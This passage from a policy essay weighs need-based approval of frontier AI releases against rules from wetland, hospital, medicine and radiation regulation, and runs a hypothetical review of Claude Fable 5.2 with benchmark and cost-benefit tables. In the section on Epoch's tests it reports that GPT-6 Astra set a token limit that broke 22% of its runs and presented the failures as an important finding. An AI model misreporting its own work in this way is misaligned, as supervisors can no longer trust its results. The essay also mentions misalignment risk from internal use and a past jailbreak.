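**Approving classes of deployment** would save the most time. According to the Army Corps of Engineers, a notice under one of its nationwide permits took 55 days on average in fiscal year 2024, and a standard individual permit took 253. Individual permits cover more damaging projects, which would probably take longer anyway. But the Corps believes the gap encourages developers to reduce the damage their projects do to qualify for the quicker route. The Corps can still attach conditions, or require an individual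 permit if a project looks worse than the rest of its class.

An AI regulator might approve a class of hosted models with safeguards at least as good as those of a model it has already reviewed, and examine models with published weights case by case. This would give developers in a hurry a reason to host their models rather than publish the weights. The wetland law also requires the activities in each class to have minimal effects when added together, and a similar rule for AI would help with Raman and colleagues' worry about many small increases in risk. The weakness of approving models by class is that an atypical model can have a dangerous new ability that nobody notices until after its release.

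**Deadlines** matter most if the law specifies what happens when the regulator misses one. A developer can usually start work if the Corps hasn't replied within 45 days of receiving a complete notice, though there are exceptions, including for some projects that might affect endangered species. An AI law could likewise treat the regulator's silence as approval for a hosted model but not for published weights. An overworked regulator can get around such a deadline by declaring applications incomplete, so the law would also have to limit requests for more information.

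**Expiry dates** have worked in different systems. From 1935, before it had a need clause, Norway limited each medicine's approval to five years. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments had to submit essential uses every year, according to the climate policy organization C2ES (2016). The treaty's experts also had to consider which earlier exemptions should end, so a use came up for review even if nobody complained about it.

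A five-year approval is far too long for a frontier model, and even a one-year approval may outlast the model's time at the frontier. An expiry date doesn't affect weights that are already published. But it might prevent a problem that Courtemanche and Garuccio see in hospital laws, where a provider may keep capacity it no longer needs because it might not be allowed to expand again. A developer could keep an old model on sale for the same reason.

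Taking away a model that people rely on is harder than limiting it from the start. When a company applied in 1946 to sell penicillin in Norway in forms such as pastilles, officials worried about overuse. They reluctantly agreed but banned repeat prescriptions. Hobæk and Lie think decisions like this worked partly because doctors and patients had not yet formed habits.

**A capability threshold** would spare smaller developers the cost of review, but regulators would have to update it as the technology changes. Hospital regulators have a similar problem with spending limits, which cover more projects as prices rise. In 2026, Delaware exempted major medical equipment costing less than $5.8 million, and it will raise the limit with inflation, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *CON Quarterly*. Rhode Island raised its spending threshold the same year (Hopkins, 2026, *Rhode Island updates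 Certificate of Need rules*). A fixed limit on training computation would likewise cover more models as computing gets cheaper, and it would miss equally capable models trained with less computation.

Setting the threshold relative to the best existing models would solve that problem, but the regulator would then spend its time on the applicants most likely to pass, because a model that is better than everything on the market has the strongest claim to be needed. Most duplicates of older models would fall below the threshold and avoid review. The need test would affect decisions mainly when several of the best models are about equally good, as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were in November 2026.

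## A trial need review of a frontier model release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on November 9, 2026. No regulator reviewed whether anyone needed it, and no law required a review. But Anthropic and outside testers have published enough about the model to support a hypothetical review. It can follow the steps of an environmental review, then apply the rules from four older fields to the result.

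### The deployment and its purpose

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model went to subscribers on five plans, from individual to enterprise, and to developers through the platforms of Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same model is deployed separately to approved organizations, as Mythos 5.2, and to Anthropic's own staff, who began using it before the launch. Anthropic reports that during testing the model helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A review timed to the public launch would have come too late to decide whether staff could use the model.

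A narrow purpose-and-need statement might be "to offer Anthropic's most capable model to all its customers in November 2026". This rules out delaying the release or restricting it to some customers. It also rules out internal use, a specialized model and anything made by a competitor. As with the Toledo cargo hub, the only options left are to approve the release or take no action.

A broad statement might be "to help people do difficult technical work that existing models do badly". All the alternatives would then count to some degree, as would improving Opus 5.5, using a rival's model or hiring more engineers. Even under this statement, help with everyday emails and routine code would not count as a benefit, because existing models already do that work well.

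A reasonable compromise is to state the need as "to give Anthropic's customers a better tool for difficult technical work". Reviewers would then exclude competitors' products and hiring as alternatives, but still consider restricted release, delay and a specialized model. This wording also matches Anthropic's marketing of Fable 5.2 as a model for its customers' hardest technical work.

### What no action would have meant

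If Anthropic had not released Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 would have stayed on sale. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, so many customers would have lost little. Mowshowitz uses Opus 5.5 for most things and finds it better than Fable 5.2 for editing. Fable 5.1 would presumably have stayed on sale too, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

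The rival models are harder to describe because they changed within days. Anthropic's launch figures compare Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as leading in software engineering, science and professional work. By November 17, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as a model for users' hardest projects, which is almost exactly Fable 5.2's purpose.

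A reviewer who counted only the models on sale on November 9 would therefore have overstated what the public stood to lose. The change was easy to foresee in general terms. Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* on launch day that competing models from OpenAI and Google were inevitable and would come soon. But a regulator can hardly refuse a product because a competitor may launch another later, unless competitors must disclose their plans.

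"No action" could mean that Anthropic's staff continue to use the model, as they did before the launch, or that Anthropic shelves it completely. This trial review uses the second meaning, so it treats internal use as a separate alternative with its own benefits and harms.

*Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June to government directives. The withdrawal was a real instance of what environmental review calls the no-action alternative. Some customers presumably went back to an Opus model, while others switched to a competitor or waited. Anthropic's usage and billing records from those weeks would be better evidence of what people do without a Fable model than any forecast.

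### The alternatives

Under a restricted release, Anthropic would give the model only to organizations with an approved technical purpose. Many people who have hard problems but no institutional backing would not get access.

A one-month delay would give Anthropic time to improve its safeguards, but a month is a large part of the time a model stays the company's newest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which describes its tests of that model, is dated September 1, 69 days before Fable 5.2 launched. If Fable 5.2 also stayed Anthropic's newest model for 69 days, customers would lose 43% of that time to a 30-day delay. The loss would be smaller if the delay pushed back the next model as well.

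Internal use would preserve some public benefit, because Anthropic could publish what its staff achieved with the model, such as the formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that it produced in 30 hours during testing. Keeping the model inside the company would also stop the public from misusing it, but would do much less to reduce the risk from misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August about earlier models, argues that several kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through outside use.

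A specialized model might be strong in software and hardware design but weak in biology. Anthropic would have to build it first, so it might not be practicable in time. Leaving out cybersecurity skills would also be difficult, because good software engineering draws on many of them.

### Evidence of benefit

The largest published gain relevant to paid work is on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and a model's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. The best model scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, nearly double Opus 5.5's 21.3%.

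The gains on other tests are uneven. All the figures in this table come from Anthropic.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 64.9% | 39.4% | 29.8%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5%, GPT-6 Astra |
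| Coding (FrontierCode) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4% | 64.4% | 72.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 53.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon |

On a further test of knowledge work, which ranks models by comparing their finished documents, Opus 5.5 came out slightly ahead of Fable 5.2.

A model with a higher success rate can cost less overall than one with a lower price. Suppose one attempt at a freelance project uses a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, which costs $16 with Fable 5.2, and a person then spends an hour checking the result at $50. If 41.3% of Fable 5.2's attempts succeed, each acceptable project costs about $160. At Opus 5.5's success rate of 21.3%, checking alone would cost about $235 per acceptable project, so Opus 5.5 would cost more even if its tokens were free.

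That calculation applies only to work like the projects in the index. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A real client changes the instructions halfway through. Price also limits the benefit. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks. Customers will notice this without a regulator's help because they pay the bill, but the price doesn't include any harm to other people.

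Epoch AI's tests come closer to real employment because its researchers grade models by hand on Epoch's own work, against the standard they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. In November Hong put GPT-6.2 Astra at 65% and Fable 5.2 at 82%. None of the six models tested met the full standard on any task.

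The value of those 17 points depends on how hard it is to fix what the model missed. If repair time were proportional to the missing share, a ten-hour task would need 3.5 hours of repair after a 65% result and 1.8 hours after an 82% result. But Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A supervisor might take longer to find that mistake than to rerun the experiment. The tasks also come from a single research organization, and hospitals or factories may get quite different results.

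In cybersecurity, a model's ability to find software flaws can be less beneficial than it seems, because users are safer only once somebody fixes the flaws. Suppose maintainers can repair 200 flaws a month and existing models already find 1,000. A new model that finds 1,500 adds no protection unless it also speeds up repairs.

### Evidence of harm

Anthropic acknowledges that people could misuse the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous biological weapons. A need review has to estimate how much the release would add to the danger from Opus 5.5. With safeguards off, the new model scored 76.3% on a test of cybersecurity scenarios, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. It rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software flaws, compared with 81.3%, and scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, compared with 82.6%.

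These increases are moderate, but they might matter a lot if the extra tasks are the ones that used to stop an attacker. The tests also can't measure how many attackers there are or what they would attempt.

Fable 5.2's safeguards are meant to keep ordinary users from reaching these abilities. When the safeguards flag a question, most Claude applications pass it to an model older than Opus 5.5, which is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. If the safeguards caught every harmful request, the general release would add no misuse in these two fields, so the added harm depends mostly on how many requests get through. If users made 1,000 harmful requests and 2% evaded the safeguards, 20 would reach the full model, and halving the failure rate would prevent 10 of them. Safeguards can fail, as the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June showed.

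The system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also covers biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold, for novel chemical or biological weapons, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Another possible harm is that the model speeds up AI research faster than anyone can make the results safe. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as noting that this was Anthropic's first release since a third-party report on how far AI is accelerating the company's research. Refusing the public release would do little to prevent this harm, because most of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's own staff using the model.

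Anthropic already assesses some risks by comparing a new model with one on sale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on the finding that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. A reviewer could assess benefits the same way. A model that resembles its predecessor would then be safer to release, but there would also be less reason to release it.

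### Benefit and harm in one table

None of this evidence measures benefit and harm in a common unit. The figures in the following table are illustrative, not estimates. They compare each option with taking no action and assume for now that rivals offer nothing similar.

| Option (illustrative figures) | Benefit | Harm from misuse | Harm from model failure | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | 30 | 12 | 58 |
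| One-month delay | 65 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Restricted release | 55 | 5 | 8 | 42 |
| Specialized model | 32 | 2 | 2 | 28 |
| Internal use only | 20 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model failure means harm that nobody intended, such as misaligned behavior. More than half of this harm (7 of 12 units) comes from internal use, in line with the argument in Anthropic's risk report. Of the 100 units of benefit, 20 come from use by Anthropic's staff and 80 from customers. The delay reduces the customers' benefit by 43%, which leaves a total of about 65 units.

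On these figures, the general release has the highest net benefit but also does the most harm. Its net benefit is only slightly higher than the delay's, and the two would be equal if harm from misuse were 38 instead of 30. No published evidence is good enough to distinguish 30 from 38.

### What rivals would supply anyway

Let r be rival replacement, here the share of benefit and misuse that would occur anyway if Anthropic withheld Fable 5.2. Failures of Fable 5.2 itself are different, because a rival's model doesn't become less reliable when Fable 5.2 is absent. The net benefit of each option is then

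net benefit = (1 − r) × (benefit − misuse) − model failure

For the general release with r at 0.5, this gives 0.5 × (100 − 30) − 12 = 23.

| Net benefit (illustrative figures) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 58 | 23 | −5 |
| One-month delay | 50 | 20 | −4 |
| Restricted release | 42 | 17 | −3 |
| Specialized model | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| Internal use only | 13 | 3 | −5 |
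| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The general release ranks first until r reaches 0.75, when the specialized model overtakes it. Above about 0.83, the general release does more harm than good, because rivals provide most of its benefit while its own chance of failure is unchanged.

If rivals replaced benefit and misuse at the same rate and the model had no failures of its own, replacement would shrink every option's score by the same proportion. It would never change which option was best or turn a net benefit into a net harm, so a reviewer who assumes equal rates can treat a near-duplicate as harmless. The difficult cases arise when the rates differ. A release then looks better if its rivals have weak safeguards. Rivals with strong safeguards might replace 90% of the benefit but only 50% of the misuse, and the general release would score 10 − 15 − 12 = −17. Rivals with weak safeguards might replace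 50% of the benefit and 90% of the misuse, and it would score 50 − 3 − 12 = 35.

Published test scores allow a rough estimate of r for benefits. Opus 5.5 stays on sale either way, so the relevant figure is how much of Fable 5.2's gain over Opus 5.5 a rival also achieves:

r = (rival's score − Opus 5.5's score) ÷ (Fable 5.2's score − Opus 5.5's score)

The share replaced is (68.1 − 58.7) ÷ (74.6 − 58.7), or 0.59, on the scientific research test. It is 0.42 for software engineering and 0.90 for reading charts. It is zero for freelance projects, robotics and the FrontierCode coding test, because no listed rival beat Opus 5.5. It is effectively 1 for business workflows, because Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2. The results for this one model cover almost the whole range from no replacement to complete replacement.

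The formula treats each percentage point as equally valuable and assumes that the rival succeeds on the same tasks. It also goes out of date quickly. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra would have raised r for many uses, though not evenly. Kan and colleagues ranked the model first across eleven fields but found it bad at software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found a similar pattern in the previous generation, with GPT-6 Astra earning a record score for mathematics but placing behind Fable 5.1 for software. A programmer who lost access to Fable 5.2 would probably miss it more than a mathematician would.

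### When the rule binds every developer

r also depends on which developers need the regulator's permission. If only Anthropic needs it, OpenAI and Google can serve the customers Anthropic loses, and r might be 0.9. If every developer needs it, the regulator could also refuse GPT-6.2 Astra. Only models already on sale could then replace Fable 5.2, and r might fall to 0.5 or lower. The net benefit of the general release is −5 when r is 0.9 and 23 when r is 0.5, although the model is the same. The same release can therefore look more necessary under a strict industry-wide rule than under a rule for one company.

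Suppose two developers apply with nearly identical models, and each model would replace 90% of the other. The regulator reviews the first while the second is not on sale, finds a net benefit of 58 and approves it. It then reviews the second with the first now on sale, finds a net benefit of −5 and refuses it. If the second developer had applied first, the regulator would have approved its model instead. If the regulator judges each application assuming the other model will be on sale, it refuses both, and the public loses a net benefit of 58.

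Reviewing the two together avoids that mistake. Approving one model gives 58, approving both gives 53 and approving neither gives 0. But approving only one gives its developer a monopoly on that level of ability. Anthropic cut the price of its Fable models by a fifth in November, when strong rivals were on the market. A regulator might reasonably accept 5 units of extra risk to preserve price competition.

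A US rule could not bind foreign developers. If a foreign company offered a comparable model or published its weights, r would stay high no matter how strict the American regulator was.

### Four rules, four verdicts

A certificate-of-need agency would compare demand with existing capacity. Suppose the 100 units of benefit represent demand for difficult work that Opus 5.5 can't meet, and rivals can meet a share r of that demand. Suppose the agency also requires at least 20 units of unmet demand before it approves a new product, much as Kentucky requires 250 patients. It would approve the release at r = 0.5, which leaves 50 units unmet, but refuse it at r = 0.9, which leaves only 10.

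A NEPA-style rule would require the agency to publish both tables and take comments, but would then allow it to approve the general release even with a score of −5. A least-damaging-alternative rule, like the one for wetlands, would require the agency to refuse the release if a practicable alternative served the purpose with less harm. A rule modelled on UK radiation law would have the agency approve the release if its benefit exceeded its harm.

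| Rule applied to the general release | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of need | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| NEPA-style review | May approve | May approve | May approve |
| Least damaging, narrow purpose | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Least damaging, compromise purpose | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Radiation-style, all benefits counted | Approve | Approve | Approve |
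| Radiation-style, only added benefits counted | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The verdicts differ because each rule uses different figures from the tables. The certificate-of-need verdict depends only on demand and capacity, so it would be the same if harm from misuse were ten times as large, though real agencies usually have other criteria that could account for such harm. Officials could reach the opposite verdict by counting demand for all tasks rather than only difficult ones, since existing models may have ample capacity for everyday work.

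The least-damaging-alternative rule requires officials to choose the practicable option that does the least harm. Under the narrow purpose, only the general release puts Anthropic's best model in every customer's hands in November, so officials approve it. Under the compromise purpose, the specialized model does the least harm, with 4 units compared with 42 for the general release. If nobody can build it in time, the restricted release is next, with 13. Officials must then refuse the general release even at r = 0, where it has the highest net benefit. Similarly, they must refuse a permit to build on a wetland if a dry site is affordable, even if the dry site is much less valuable to the public.

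The two radiation-style verdicts reflect a difference between UK guidance and practice. Under the guidance, the general release would pass with 100 units of benefit and 42 of harm. If officials counted only the added benefit, as they did with Sentec's gas meter, the release would fail at r = 0.9.

The verdict under a wetland-style rule therefore depends on how the purpose is worded, and two of the other verdicts depend on whether rival models would replace the one under review. Under a NEPA-style rule, the outcome depends on what officials want to do and whether anyone can embarrass or sue them. The size of the benefit affects the outcome surprisingly little, even though applicants would spend most of their effort proving it.

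### How an applicant could game the figures, and what a reviewer could check

A developer that writes its own purpose statement will write a narrow one. A reviewer could prevent this by basing the statement on what the developer tells its customers. Anthropic could not easily claim that all its customers need Fable 5.2 while advising most of them to start with Opus 5.5. If a need test became law, though, developers would quickly stop publishing such advice.

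An applicant could also choose a weak model for comparison. On the FrontierCode test, Fable 5.2 scored 16.7 points higher than Fable 5.1 but only 3.6 higher than Opus 5.5. On the ranking of finished documents, it was 116 points ahead of Fable 5.1 but 15 behind Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better comparison for a need review, though a product announcement would naturally use Fable 5.1. For each task, the reviewer should insist on a comparison with the best model already on sale, with the same budget for both.

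The developer also should not be able to make the new model seem more necessary by making the older one worse. It could withdraw Opus 5.5, raise its price or hold back an improvement until the regulator approved the new model. To limit this, a reviewer could compare the new model with Opus 5.5 as it was offered some months before the application, including its price and usage limits at the time.

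An applicant might be tempted most by the trick of using two values of r, one near zero for benefits because no rival offers them, and one near 1 for misuse because criminals can get the same help elsewhere. In the illustrative table, this would raise the general release from 58 to 88 by removing all 30 units of misuse. The applicant might be right if rivals are capable but careless. The reviewer should start with one value for both and make the applicant prove any difference, for example by testing how often each company's safeguards fail against the same attacks. Some of that evidence would have to come from rivals, who have their own reasons to slant it.

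Benefit claims need their own checks. Customer testimonials are poor evidence because the developer picks them, and Mowshowitz describes those for Fable 5.2 as still AI-written. A reviewer could instead ask how many flaws were fixed, rather than just found, and how much of the model's completed work clients accepted. The reviewer could also run a blind trial in which customers supply real tasks, either Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 does each one, and judges grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

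A trial like this can confirm a large gain with few tasks, but confirming a small one takes many more. A common rule of thumb is that each model needs 16p(1 − p) ÷ d² tasks, where p is the average success rate and d is the difference to be detected. Detecting a gap like that on the Remote Labor Index, between success rates of 21.3% and 41.3%, would take about 86 tasks per model. Detecting one like that on FrontierCode, between 45.5% and 49.1%, would take about 3,100 per model. Few regulators could grade 6,200 pieces of work by hand, so small claimed gains would mostly go unchecked. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce the number needed somewhat.

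After the release, a reviewer could rerun a sample of real Fable 5.2 requests on Opus 5.5 and ask judges whether the older model's answers would have been good enough. This would show what share of use duplicated what the older model could already do, although it would miss requests that nobody makes until a better model exists. Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, so a sample would often be available. But customers sent that data to get work done, and using it to assess need would require legal authority and strong privacy protection. The reviewer would also have to work quickly. If the next model follows after another 69 days, a reviewer who samples the first month of requests would have less than six weeks to grade the answers before the developer applies again.
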